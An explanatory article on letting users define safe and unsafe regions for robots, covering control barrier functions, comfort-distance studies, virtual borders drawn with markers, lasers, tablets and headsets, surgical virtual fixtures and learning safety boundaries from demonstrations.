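# How users can set safe and unsafe regions for robots: demonstrations, adjustable interfaces and ranking queries

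## What are safe and unsafe regions, and why let users set them?

In robotics, a safe region is a set of situations that a robot may enter, and an unsafe region is a set that it must avoid. Sometimes a region is just an area of floor, such as a bathroom that a robot vacuum cleaner should stay out of. But a situation can also include how fast the robot moves, how it holds a tool and how close a person sits. Engineers have usually fixed the boundary between the two in advance. Researchers are increasingly looking for ways to let the people around the robot, such as surgeons, factory workers or people waiting for a drink, set part of that boundary.

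When a robot arm serves coffee to a person seated at a desk, three numbers describe the situation well enough for most purposes: the distance to the person's arm, the robot's speed and the tilt of the cup. Together they make up the state. A real arm needs a longer list, but the ideas are the same. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a user study on a similar task, with a minimum distance to the person's arm and a maximum tilt of the cup.

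### Failure, and the states that lead to it

The failure set contains the states in which harm is occurring. Here, those are the states in which the cup is hitting the person's arm or has tipped far enough to spill coffee.

Avoiding the failure set isn't enough, because a moving robot can't stop instantly. Suppose the arm moves straight at the person at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m. If the arm is 0.20 m from the person at that speed, it hasn't made contact yet, but braking can no longer prevent it from doing so. The unsafe set is the failure set plus all such states, and the safe set is everything else. At 1 m/s, the unsafe set extends 0.25 m beyond the failure set.

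That margin depends heavily on speed. The robot needs about 6 cm at 0.5 m/s and a metre at 2 m/s. A point 20 cm from the person's arm is therefore safe for a slow cup but unsafe for a fast one, so a single line on the desk can't mark the safe region for both speeds. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of robot safety, shows the same effect with a simulated car on a race track, where the safe set shrinks inward from the track's edges as the car's speed rises.

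For more complicated robots, engineers compute the unsafe set by working backwards from failure, which is called reachability analysis. They find the states from which failure is unavoidable within a tenth of a second, then within two tenths, and so on. As *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) notes, the set typically stops growing eventually. For the coffee arm at 1 m/s, it stops after half a second, which is how long the braking takes. The same method can allow for the worst that might happen around the robot. If the person reaches towards the cup at 0.5 m/s during that half second, they use up another 0.25 m and the margin doubles, assuming they stop when the robot does.

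Some failures are visible to a camera but hard to write as an equation in distances and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats one such failure, the spilling of a bag's contents. It still distinguishes the small set of images that show the spill from the larger set that show situations in which the robot will spill the contents whatever it does next.

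### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter is a program that sits between the robot's task controller and its motors. It checks each planned action and replaces any that would lead into the unsafe set. Wang and colleagues split the filter into three parts: a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot in the safe set, and a rule for intervening. For the coffee arm, the fallback is to brake and hold the cup level.

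The rule for intervening affects how smoothly the robot moves. A filter can leave the task controller alone until the robot reaches the boundary and then switch to the fallback. That restricts the robot least, but if the task controller keeps moving the arm towards the person, the arm may jerk back and forth between advancing and braking. Alternatively, at every control cycle the filter can look for the permitted action closest to the one the task controller proposed, which Wang and colleagues describe as producing a smoother correction. In either case the guarantee holds only if the robot starts inside the safe set, so a filter can't prevent a collision if it is switched on when the robot is 10 cm from the person's arm and moving towards it at 1 m/s.

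Filters of the smoother kind often rest on a control barrier function, or CBF. This is a function h that takes a state and returns a number. Yang and colleagues, and before them Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, state three conditions for it:

1. h is at least 0 on every safe state.
2. h is below 0 on every unsafe state.
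3. Wherever h is at least 0, the robot acts so that dh/dt ≥ −α(h). Here α is a function that increases with h and equals 0 when h is 0.

The third condition limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the robot nears the boundary. At the boundary, where h = 0, h may not fall at all, so the robot can't cross. A common choice for the limit is α(h) = γh, where γ is the response gain.

The coffee arm makes this concrete. Let d be the distance left before the failure set begins, and v the speed towards the person. A suitable function is h = d − v²/4, the distance left minus the distance needed to stop. If u is the arm's acceleration towards the person, then dh/dt = −v − uv/2. Full braking (u = −2) makes this exactly zero, so the arm always has at least one action that satisfies condition 3. With γ = 1 per second, the condition simplifies to u ≤ −2 + 2h/v. Here is what it demands of an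 arm that moves at 1 m/s:

| Distance left (d) | h | What the arm may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.25 m | 2 | accelerate at up to 2 m/s² |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 | brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder |
| 0.25 m | 0 | brake at the full 2 m/s² |

A larger gain would let the arm keep its speed for longer and brake later.

Condition 3 is needed because, as Yang and colleagues explain, a fast vehicle can pass a simple check that h is positive right up to the boundary and then be unable to stop. The condition also reveals badly chosen functions, such as plain distance, h = d. With 10 cm left and the arm moving at 1 m/s, h is falling at 1 m/s and no command can change that instantly, but the condition (again with γ = 1) allows h to fall at only 0.1 m/s. No action satisfies the condition, so h = d is not a valid CBF for this arm.

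A valid CBF can still be too cautious to be useful. For example, a robot arm serving coffee might put the cup down where the person can't reach it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the set a barrier certifies must exclude every failure state and can be at most as large as the true safe set. It can easily be smaller. Wang and colleagues say that CBFs are often more conservative than necessary and that there is no universal recipe for building one, which is one reason researchers have tried to learn them from examples.

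According to *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), the standard methods assume that somebody specified the failure set perfectly before the robot started. It is reasonable to ask an engineer to do this for contact and spills, but much less reasonable to ask them to define how close is too close.

### Hazard and discomfort

A robot can injure someone by scalding them or hitting them with its arm, but it can also cause discomfort just by bringing a cup closer than that person likes. Researchers call the judgement behind this discomfort "perceived safety". *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of how people respond to four-legged robots, notes that people may feel unsafe even when there is no physical risk.

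The two boundaries can be far apart. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s. Each person pressed a mouse button when the robot was as close as they found comfortable. The researchers then estimated boundaries meant to suit 80% of people, which ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 m depending on how the robot held its arms. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm farther away when its arms were held fully forward than when they hung down. A robot that brakes like the coffee arm would need 4 cm to stop from 0.4 m/s. Even with a generous allowance for the humanoid's 45 cm reach, the distance people needed for comfort was ten times the braking distance.

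Discomfort may not depend on the same quantities as hazard. A robot's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, which makes fast motion more hazardous. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023) varied a robot arm's motion beside first-time users and found that the overlap between the robot's workspace and the person's significantly affected comfort, but speed did not. One null result doesn't show that speed is irrelevant to comfort, and *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) cites a review of human-robot collaboration that lists speed among the causes of workers' mental stress, along with the robot's size, its path and its contacts with people.

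People also differ in how much distance they want. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) recounts work by Walters and colleagues in which timid and nervous people wanted more distance and proactive people accepted less. The person's role matters too. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi staged a mock medical evacuation with 61 participants, in which a wheeled robot carried 31 of them and the other 30 stood by. The researchers computed how much of a safe margin remained after subtracting the stopping distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then raised that number to a power ρ, chosen for each person so that the result matched what the person reported. With half the margin left, a person with the bystanders' average ρ of 0.97 would score the situation at about 0.51, while a person with the passengers' average of 0.29 would score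 it at 0.82. One bystander's ρ was 2.87, which gives 0.14.

So an average boundary would suit few of these people. A person with a low ρ may also still feel unsafe overall. The people whom the robot carried were more tolerant of closeness according to the model, but they gave lower general safety ratings than the bystanders (4.23 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale).

Comfort also changes over time, but the direction isn't obvious. In the long-term study by Walters and colleagues, the distance that people wanted shrank over the first one or two sessions and then stayed roughly steady. Pandey and colleagues report the opposite for the people their robot carried, with the fitted safety score falling from 0.88 on the first trial to 0.83 on the second. But the average of the same group's direct ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the study is weak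 evidence that repeated exposure makes people uneasy.

### The case for user-specific filters, and a worry about it

Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue from this variation that assistive and collaborative robots need safety filters fitted to the individual. They compare robots to cars, which a cautious passenger will stop using if they drive too aggressively and an impatient one if they drive too slowly. Most research on adaptive robots is about adapting how the robot does its task, and Prabhakar and Billard think this leaves out safety, the factor most likely to decide whether a newcomer keeps using the robot. For a single-purpose machine such as a robotic wheelchair, they would learn one filter per user. For an arm that both pours water and wipes surfaces, they would learn one per task,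 since the same person may judge the arm differently in each. Because people get used to robots, users should also be able to revise the filter by relabelling old examples.

This is a position paper and reports no experiment. Remarks from the twelve participants in Yang and colleagues' coffee study offer it some support. One said a boundary trained on their own demonstrations was "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". Another found the boundary trained on everybody's data "overly safe", because the robot dodged an arm that was nowhere near it. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

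However, people may mistake a comfort setting for protection. After a month, the person at the desk might be used to the arm and move the limit from 40 cm to 15 cm, but an arm moving at 1 m/s still needs 25 cm to stop. Someone who sets a generous limit may also wrongly assume that the robot will keep its distance even if its camera loses sight of them. Gao and colleagues say that their comfort boundary complements physical limits and does not replace them. They want those limits to remain an independent hard constraint that depends on braking, sensing errors and controller reliability.

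Prabhakar and Billard don't really disagree. They propose that the user's filter could run together with the standard filters. If every action has to pass both, the user can add caution but can't remove the caution that the physics requires. This answers the worst version of the worry, but it somewhat weakens the original argument, because an impatient user can speed up the robot only where somebody's comfort setting had slowed it down. It also leaves open which limits belong in the standard filters.

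### Who sets a boundary, and by what means

End-users, domain experts and roboticists each know different things about which regions are safe. End-users use a robot or work beside it and have no training in robotics. Domain experts, such as surgeons and therapists, know the task very well but usually not the machine. Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming*, found that the healthcare and industrial specialists for whom researchers build robot programming tools may have a technical education but tend to have little or no background in programming or robotics. Roboticists need to know control theory, kinematics (the geometry of how joints move a limb), path planning and much more. In the coffee example, the person at the desk can tell when the cup feels too close. A therapist may know that a particular patient's arm jerks without warning. The roboticist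 should work out the stopping distance, and the other two shouldn't be asked for it or for a formula for h.

They therefore need other ways to convey a boundary. A person can mark it by drawing a forbidden area on a map or in the space around the robot. They can demonstrate it, as participants in Yang and colleagues' study did by moving their own arms around a paused robot to show which positions were safe. They can describe it in a sentence or with a picture. In *AnySafe* (2025), for example, the user chooses an image to specify what the filter should avoid while the robot is running. They can adjust an existing boundary, for instance by changing a distance or a gain. Or they can watch the robot behave in several ways and rank what they saw, and the robot infers the boundary from the ranking without the person having to give any numbers.

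## How can a person mark a forbidden region directly?

The most direct way to set a boundary is to show it to the robot. A homeowner can draw a line around a carpet, a factory worker can put an invisible box over a toolbox, and a surgeon can outline the bone that a saw may cut. The robot has very little to infer, because the person supplies the outline. Most research is on floors, where an outline needs only two dimensions.

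### How a line becomes an obstacle

Many home robots navigate with an occupancy grid map, a floor plan made of small square cells. Each cell holds the probability that something solid is there, which is close to 1 for walls and furniture and close to 0 for open floor. *Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) used cells 2.5 cm across, so the map of its 6.1 × 3.5 m laboratory had about 34,000 cells.

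A no-go zone is an edit to this map. Sprute and colleagues describe it with a chain of points on the floor, a seed point on the side the robot should avoid, and an occupancy probability for the cells on that side. A closed chain makes a polygon, such as the outline of a carpet. If the chain is open, the software extends both ends in a straight line to the edge of the map, so a short stroke can close off a large part of a room. The software then spreads from the seed point through neighbouring cells until it meets the chain or a wall. Every cell it reaches gets the new probability, normally 1, and the other cells keep their old values. Marking a 2 by 1.25 m carpet changes 4,000 cells.

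The path planner needs no change. It looks for the best route through free cells and now treats the carpet as a solid obstacle. To check this, Sprute and colleagues gave a robot a goal on the far side of a carpet. The robot planned a path straight across the carpet before the edit and around it afterwards.

In an earlier version of the method, described in *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots*, Sprute, Rasch and colleagues (2017) merged the user's zone with the existing map by giving each cell the higher of its two values. A person could therefore add forbidden cells but not erase a wall. Prabhakar and Billard likewise wanted a user's safety filter to add to the standard ones without overriding them. In *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019) suggest that zones could also come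 in degrees, with a probability of 75% meaning that the robot should stay out unless it has to enter, but they worked only with full exclusion.

A zone of this kind exists only in the map, so it depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is off by 20 cm, the border is too. The robot also has to add its stopping distance to the outline, because someone who draws around a carpet has marked only the failure set.

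### Strips, lasers and tablets

Some commercial products let people mark a forbidden region without editing a map. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can lay magnetic strips on the floor or place a beacon in a doorway so that its infrared beam turns the robot back. Sprute and colleagues accept that these methods work but object that they clutter the home and allow only certain shapes. A beacon also needs power and can block only a straight line. A strip has an advantage over a line on a map because it stays in place when the robot's position estimate drifts.

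Owners can also draw on the map the robot has already made, though matching the map to the room is difficult. A laser scanner records walls and table legs, but a flat carpet may not show up, so the owner has to guess where its corners would be on the map.

Sprute, Rasch and colleagues avoided this guesswork by having the user lead the robot along the border. The user holds a 10 cm cube with a different printed marker for each stage. One marker makes the robot follow the cube to the starting point, the next makes it record its track as it follows, and the last ends the recording. The user then turns the robot to face the side it should avoid, and the software adds the zone to the map once the robot has stood still for 10 seconds. If the border is a polygon, turning the robot to face outward forbids everything outside it and leaves the inside as the working area. Owners of some robotic mowers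 similarly steer the mower once round the edge of the lawn to set the boundary of the area to mow.

A laser pointer can replace the cube. *This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) describes a method in which the robot's camera looks for a small, round, red spot that is brighter than the floor around it, and the robot drives after the spot. The robot moves instead of staying parked because its camera sees only a limited patch of floor, and because its movement shows the user where the border will run. However, marking a border takes as long as the robot needs to drive along it.

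With an augmented-reality tablet, the user can mark a forbidden zone without waiting for the robot. The user walks round the room, aims the tablet at the floor and selects the zone's corners. The screen shows the lines and forbidden cells over the live camera picture, so the user can spot and correct mistakes at once.

Sprute and colleagues compared the three methods in the tablet study. Fifteen people with little knowledge of robotics each used all three to exclude a 2 × 1.25 m carpet. The researchers measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the drawn and true zones divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 100%. In a second experiment, one non-expert who had time to get used to the devices drew each of ten borders five times with each method.

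| Method | Accuracy, 15 first-time users | Time, 15 first-time users | Accuracy, one practised user | Time, one practised user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker cube | 65.5% | 129 s | 86.6% | 85 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 s | 84.6% | 79 s |
| Augmented-reality tablet | 68.5% | 40 s | 85.3% | 27 s |

The tablet was about three times as fast as the laser pointer and the cube, but no more accurate. It saved more time on longer borders. The practised user took 50 seconds to mark a 13 m border with the tablet, 152 with the laser pointer and 164 with the cube. Sprute and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy in the second experiment to experience. Experience probably explains part of it, but small markers on the floor also showed the practised user where each border should go, and the result comes from only one person.

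An accuracy of 68.5% doesn't show whether a zone protects the carpet. A zone that extends 16 cm past the carpet on every side gets that score, and it protects the whole carpet but also blocks some of the surrounding floor. A zone that falls 13 cm short on every side gets the same score, yet it lets the robot drive over the carpet's edges.

The tablet also did best in *A Study on Different User Interfaces for Teaching Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019), which added an on-screen graphical interface to the comparison. The 25 participants rated the tablet highest for intuitiveness, comfort, ease of learning and feedback, but 36% preferred the laser pointer, the second-largest group. To speed up the pointer, Sprute and colleagues then used cameras around the room to follow the laser spot in their smart-home study, while a display showed the resulting zone. This made marking significantly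 faster without making it less accurate. It also put cameras in the home, which is a drawback because people use virtual borders partly to protect their privacy.

The tablet is quick and easy for the end user, but it also needs expert setup. Before anyone could draw with it, somebody had to align its coordinates with the robot's map by hand, which Sprute and colleagues say isn't a job for a non-expert. A small error in this alignment rotated every zone that the practised user drew with the tablet.

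### Drawing with a headset

*MRHaD* (Taki, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tablet with a HoloLens 2, a headset that overlays graphics on the wearer's view of the room. The user pinches thumb and finger together, traces an outline on the floor and lets go. The software joins the ends of the outline and marks the map cells inside it as occupied. To delete a zone, the software goes back to the robot's original map and redraws the other zones, so that it doesn't erase any walls along with the zone.

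The researchers asked 16 people to mark off cardboard obstacles that were missing from the robot's map, once with the headset and once with a mouse and a map on a laptop. The robot then drove to a goal. With a single panel in the way, it reached the goal in 14 of 16 runs after people used the headset and in 9 of 16 after they used the laptop. With two panels and a box, it reached the goal in 11 runs with the headset and 1 with the laptop.

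Taki and colleagues measured overshoot and undershoot separately, which makes their results more useful for safety than a Jaccard index. Recall is the share of the obstacle that the zone covered, and precision is the share of the zone that really was obstacle. They gave recall priority because a gap in the zone can lead to a collision. The medians were:

| Layout | Measure | Headset | Laptop map |
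| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One panel | Recall | 97.8% | 89.3% |
| One panel | Precision | 69.3% | 33.5% |
| Two panels and a box | Recall | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| Two panels and a box | Precision | 54.1% | 34.8% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in recall for the harder layout. One obstacle in that layout seems to have been responsible, since people covered 79.3% of it with the headset and 93.5% with the laptop. Taki and colleagues think that its height and distance from the participants made depth hard to judge. The headset didn't save a significant amount of time, but participants reported less mental workload with it. Several complained of physical discomfort from wearing it or making the gestures.

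In *AR Point&Click* (Gu, Croft and Cosgun, 2022), 18 people sent a robot to a series of goals. The robot ended up significantly closer to the target when they pointed at the spot through a headset than when they tapped it on a tablet's map. The study tested goals rather than forbidden zones, and nearly all of the participants had worked with robots before. But the result fits with Sprute and colleagues' finding that their cube, laser pointer and tablet, which all let people indicate the place on the actual floor, were about equally accurate. Accuracy seems to depend mostly on working in the room instead of on a map, and speed on not having to wait for the robot.

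Even with the headset, 5 of the 16 runs in the harder layout failed. In those runs, a hand-drawn zone wasn't enough to get the robot past obstacles missing from its map.

A robot arm needs three-dimensional zones. In *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (Hoang, Chan and colleagues, 2021), users also wore a HoloLens 2 headset, but they placed virtual boxes and spheres around objects the arm should not touch. A user can create a barrier with a glance and a spoken command, or drag it from a menu, and then move, stretch or rotate it by hand. In a mock manufacturing task, 13 participants programmed the arm's path, put down a toolbox and protected it with a barrier. They finished significantly faster with the headset than with a standard program on a monitor, and were more confident that the robot wouldn't damage its surroundings.

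### Do people trust the zones they mark?

Someone who has marked a zone still has to decide how far to rely on it. Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, studied this with 30 people at Rhodes College, mostly students. They tested three ways to set the corners of a four-sided zone on the floor, each with its own feedback. When people put down four plastic cones, the robot then drove around the room for about 12 seconds and kept out of the zone. When they clicked four points on a map, the zone turned red on the map. When they placed four virtual cones by tapping on a smartphone that showed the room, a virtual fence appeared on the screen.

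Every participant used all three interfaces, one per task, in random order. With each interface they got either the matching feedback or none, so the main comparison didn't include mixtures such as setting a zone by phone and getting feedback from the robot driving around it. Participants could choose their own combinations only in a final round.

The researchers measured trust mainly by how participants handled fragile objects. In the first task, participants put a rickety table holding a fragile object inside a ready-made zone. Someone who trusted the robot could leave the table near the edge. In the second, participants divided two fragile and two durable objects between a table near the edge of a zone and one farther in. In the third, participants marked a zone around the rickety table, and the researchers took a smaller zone as a sign of greater trust. After each task, participants also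 rated whether the robot would recognise the zone, know to avoid it and actually avoid it.

The placements do seem to have captured something. People put fragile objects on the riskier table in 16 of 60 cases and durable ones in 29 of 60. The averages for the three interfaces, with and without feedback, were:

| | Cones | Map | Phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from table to edge, ready-made zone | 40 cm | 41 cm | 32 cm |
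| Distance from table to edge, participant's own zone | 29 cm | 32 cm | 22 cm |
| Size of participant's own zone | 1.19 m² | 1.92 m² | 1.15 m² |
| Found it extremely easy to use | 73% | 23% | 53% |
| Preferred it | 17% | 23% | 60% |

People trusted the map least. Most found the cones extremely easy to use, but few preferred them, and people also trusted the phone slightly more than the cones. Hudspeth and colleagues had correctly expected people to trust the cones more than the map, but they hadn't expected the phone to match or beat the cones.

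People who watched the robot drive round the zone gave it higher trust ratings than those who got no feedback after placing cones (4.5 against 4.1 out of 5), yet they acted more cautiously, marking zones that averaged 1.45 m², against 0.93 m² without the drive. With the virtual fence, zones were slightly smaller (1.08 against 1.22 m²) and ratings barely differed. Shading the map made little difference to the size of the zones and was associated with lower ratings (4.1 against 4.4).

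Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a robot than it can do, and unconsciously lower their expectations when they see it move. If that's right, the drive was useful because it made people leave more room. But the average for each type of feedback comes from only about five people, and the researchers didn't measure how reliably the robot kept out of the zones, so it's unclear whether the cautious or the trusting participants judged the robot more accurately. The study also covered only a first encounter with the robot, around furniture that didn't belong to the participants.

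The clearest result came when people could mix methods for setting the zone and getting feedback. For feedback, 73% wanted the robot to drive round the zone, and the most popular combination, chosen by 40%, was to set the zone by phone and then watch the robot. Hudspeth and colleagues wonder whether people wanted to check the whole system and not just the interface. That would be sensible, because the phone could show a fence even if the robot had never received the zone. A robot that steers round an empty patch of floor has almost certainly received it.

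### Boundaries for a surgeon's saw

Surgeons also mark regions, but for a tool they hold themselves. In one kind of robot-assisted knee replacement, the surgeon guides a saw or rotating cutter at the end of a robot arm. The arm moves freely while the tool stays within the bone the surgeon plans to remove, and it resists when the tool reaches the edge. This kind of software boundary is called a virtual fixture. If it keeps the tool out of an area, such as the ligaments beside the knee, it is called a forbidden-region virtual fixture.

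The surgeon first plans the operation on a three-dimensional scan of the knee. The implant's planned position determines which bone must be removed, and everything outside that volume becomes forbidden to the tool.

The software must then find the same volume in the patient on the operating table, a step called registration. The surgeon touches points on the exposed bone with a probe whose position the system measures. The software calculates the shift and rotation that best fit those points to the bone's surface in the scan. Trackers on the bones let the software update the boundary if the leg moves.

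During the cut, the arm can treat the boundary as a stiff spring. It adds no resistance inside the permitted volume, but if the tool goes a distance x past the boundary, the arm pushes back with a force of kx, where k is the stiffness. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who pushes on the tool with 20 newtons would move it 1 mm past the boundary. The system can also switch the cutter off when it leaves the permitted volume.

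The arm enforces a misplaced boundary as firmly as a correct one, so a registration error carries over into the cut. If the fit is off by 2° and the bone is 75 mm wide, the cut will be 2.6 mm too deep on one side compared with the other.

*A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reviews an early randomised trial of the Acrobot, in which 13 patients had a partial knee replacement with the robot and 15 with conventional instruments. Scans after the operation showed that leg alignment was within 2° of the plan in all 13 robotic cases but in only 6 of the 15 conventional ones. If the method had made no difference, all nine cases outside that range would have been in the conventional group in about one in 1,400 such trials. The robotic operations typically took about 10 minutes longer. Six months later, the robotic group also had better scores for knee function, but with 28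 patients the evidence for this was much weaker than the evidence for accuracy.

Later evidence on accuracy is more mixed. *Robotic Assisted Versus Manual Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty*, a meta-analysis of partial knee replacements, combined ten studies of the slope of the cut across the shin bone, covering 745 robotic and 799 manual operations. The robotic cuts were on average 1.75° closer to the target (95% confidence interval 1.07° to 2.44°). The averages for two other angles also favoured the robots, but the differences were not statistically significant. The studies' results also varied a good deal, so the pooled figure for slope is rough.

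None of this shows that patients are better off. Kayani, Konan and colleagues (2020) noted in their trial plan, *Robotic-arm assisted medial unicondylar knee arthroplasty versus jig-based unicompartmental knee arthroplasty*, that few studies had examined whether differences in accuracy affect satisfaction, function or how long the implant lasts.

RACER-Knee, a large trial of total knee replacement published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, tested Mako, the most widely used robotic system for knee replacement. The trial included 339 patients, treated by 33 surgeons at 10 British hospitals, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. It randomly assigned 171 patients to conventional surgery and 168 to robotic surgery, according to HealthDay's *Robotic arm assisted TKR offers similar outcome to conventional TKR* (2026). Neither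 the patients nor the people who assessed them knew which operation each patient had received.

The main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which measures how far patients can forget about the artificial joint in daily life. Omnicuris' *RACER Knee trial robotic vs conventional total knee replacement* (2026) reports average scores after a year of 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it, which wasn't a significant difference. Pain and walking were similar too. The robotic operations were more precise, but they took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more on average.

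This is hard to reconcile with *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* (2025), a meta-analysis that used the same score as its main outcome. RACER-Knee probably deserves more weight. Patients report this score themselves, and those who know they had the newer, more expensive operation may well rate their knee higher. Stryker, which makes Mako, paid the extra costs of the robotic surgery but took no part in the analysis.

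A virtual fixture holds the tool to the surgical plan, so a more accurate cut won't do much good if the plan isn't the best one for that patient. Edward Davis, a surgeon and one of the trial's leaders, says that surgeons need to understand better where a knee replacement should ideally sit in each patient. The benefit may also take longer to appear, for instance as fewer repeat operations, and the researchers will follow the patients for ten years.

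The trial provides less evidence about protection from injury. Serious adverse events were no more common with the robot, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the forbidden region prevented any. The Acrobot and Mako trials each compared a complete robotic system with conventional surgery, so they can't separate the effect of the boundary from that of the planning software.

### What an outline leaves out

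Every method so far produces a shape in space, which is enough when the harm depends only on where the robot is. But the coffee arm needs a wider margin the faster it moves. An outline wide enough for a fast arm may stop a slow one before the person can reach the cup, and a narrower outline may let a fast arm hit them.

Tilt is even harder to mark as a region, because a cup can spill anywhere in the room. Force is similar, since a surgeon's saw can stay within the planned volume and still press too hard on the bone. An engineer can attach such limits to a zone, such as a lower top speed, but someone has to choose the value.

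A fixed outline also fails when the thing it protects moves. The surgical systems deal with this by tracking the bone. Hoang and colleagues did the same for people, surrounding the headset wearer with a virtual cylinder that moved with them. When the cylinder crossed the arm's current path, the arm stopped and planned another. The experimenters never had to halt the robot to prevent a collision in the headset sessions, but they had to step in once or twice per participant in the monitor sessions, which had no such cylinder.

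That improves safety, but the person hasn't marked anything. An engineer chose a cylinder and tied it to the headset, so a colleague who walks past without a headset gets no protection. The planner also ran only 0.75 times a second, and someone walking at 1 m/s covers 1.3 m between plans. Despite the cylinder, about half of the participants felt slightly more at risk of a collision when using the headset than when using the monitor, and one said that the robot would hit them because they had to stand close to it. Hoang and colleagues suspect that they had made the cylinder too transparent for people to notice, and that newcomers to robots didn't realise how exposed they were without it.

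Even a perfect cylinder would have the same radius for a timid person and a bold one. The wearer could resize it, just as people can redraw a boundary that a robot learned from demonstrations, but they would still be setting only a distance. Few people could say how many degrees a full cup may tip at a given speed, but most could pick one up and show when it's about to spill.

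## How does a robot learn a boundary from examples of safety and danger?

A robot can learn a limit on tilt or distance from examples on both sides of it. Safe examples are easy to collect, but dangerous ones are harder because nobody should have to be hit by a robot to provide one. Researchers have instead had people show what comes just before the harm, supply attempts that have already failed, or judge behaviour that a computer has generated but no robot has carried out.

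### Showing danger without getting hurt

In their coffee study, Yang and colleagues asked people for near-dangerous states, which they define as states the robot must pass through before it can do harm. A robot that avoids these states therefore avoids the harm too. Around a person's forearm, they form a kind of shell, because the cup must come within a few centimetres of the skin before touching it. Likewise, the cup must tilt almost to the spilling angle before it spills.

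The person decides how thick the shell is. Someone who dislikes having the cup 30 cm away can show that distance as near-dangerous even if it is physically harmless, and the method uses that example as given. The learned boundary therefore combines hazard and discomfort without distinguishing them.

The shell also can't have holes. If someone moves their arm only in front of the robot and to its left, the robot has no examples of a cup coming down from above and has to extrapolate from the examples it does have.

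### Turning examples into a boundary

SECURE, a method by Yang and colleagues, trains a neural network to act as a control barrier function (CBF), h, which should be positive on safe states and negative on near-dangerous ones. During training, each safe example incurs a penalty of max(−h, 0) and each near-dangerous example a penalty of max(h, 0). The penalty is therefore zero when h has the correct sign and equals the absolute value of h otherwise.

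Suppose a person has shown that a cup 60 cm from their arm is safe and a cup 15 cm away is near-dangerous. With made-up outputs from the network, the penalties would be:

| Example | h early in training | Penalty | h later | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, 60 cm | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Near-dangerous, 15 cm | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, which falls here from 0.5 to 0. But these two examples don't determine where between 15 and 60 cm the boundary lies. A person who cares about the exact distance has to show states close to it on both sides. The formula also gives no penalty to a network that returns 0 for every state. Programmers can prevent this by requiring h to be on the correct side of zero by a small margin.

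To test this step by itself, Yang and colleagues simulated a robot that moves on a plane and must avoid a round obstacle. A formula gives the correct boundary for this problem. They used it to label 800 safe and 800 unsafe states, trained the network on them and tested it on 9 million others. Even with perfect labels, the network classified 1.9% of the safe states as unsafe and 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe. The errors probably cluster near the boundary, where a safety filter most needs to be accurate.

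### Choosing a safe action

SECURE separately learns a policy, a program that proposes actions for each state, from demonstrations of the task. A safety filter, which Yang and colleagues call a shield, then checks the proposed actions against h.

For each candidate action, the shield uses a model of the robot to predict the next state and checks the CBF condition, which limits how fast h may fall. Suppose h is 0.4, the robot gets a new command every 0.2 seconds and the response gain is 1 per second. Then h may fall by at most 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in one step. An action that takes h to 0.35 passes, but one that takes it to 0.25 fails, even though the next state would still be on the safe side of the boundary.

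The policy proposes a range of actions, with a mean and a spread in each direction. The shield chooses from that range as follows:

1. It draws a batch of actions at random and keeps those that satisfy the condition.
2. If enough of them pass (more than a tenth in most of the experiments), it averages them. The average tends to stay closer to what the policy was aiming at than a single random draw would.
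3. It checks the average too. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of the two leads straight into it. When the average fails, the shield uses the safe action nearest to it.
4. If too few actions pass, it widens the range and draws again.

The shield widens the range mainly along the directions in which trial actions led into danger. If the policy is pushing the cup towards someone's arm, the new batch varies more along the line between the cup and the arm, so it includes more actions that slow down or retreat. The cup's height and sideways motion stay closer to what the task requires.

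SECURE's targeted widening of the range made a large difference in a simulated task where a robot arm had to push a top-heavy block without knocking it over. The arm succeeded in 96.6% of attempts and never toppled the block. When the researchers instead widened the range equally in all directions, the arm succeeded in 45.8% of attempts and toppled the block in 54.2%.

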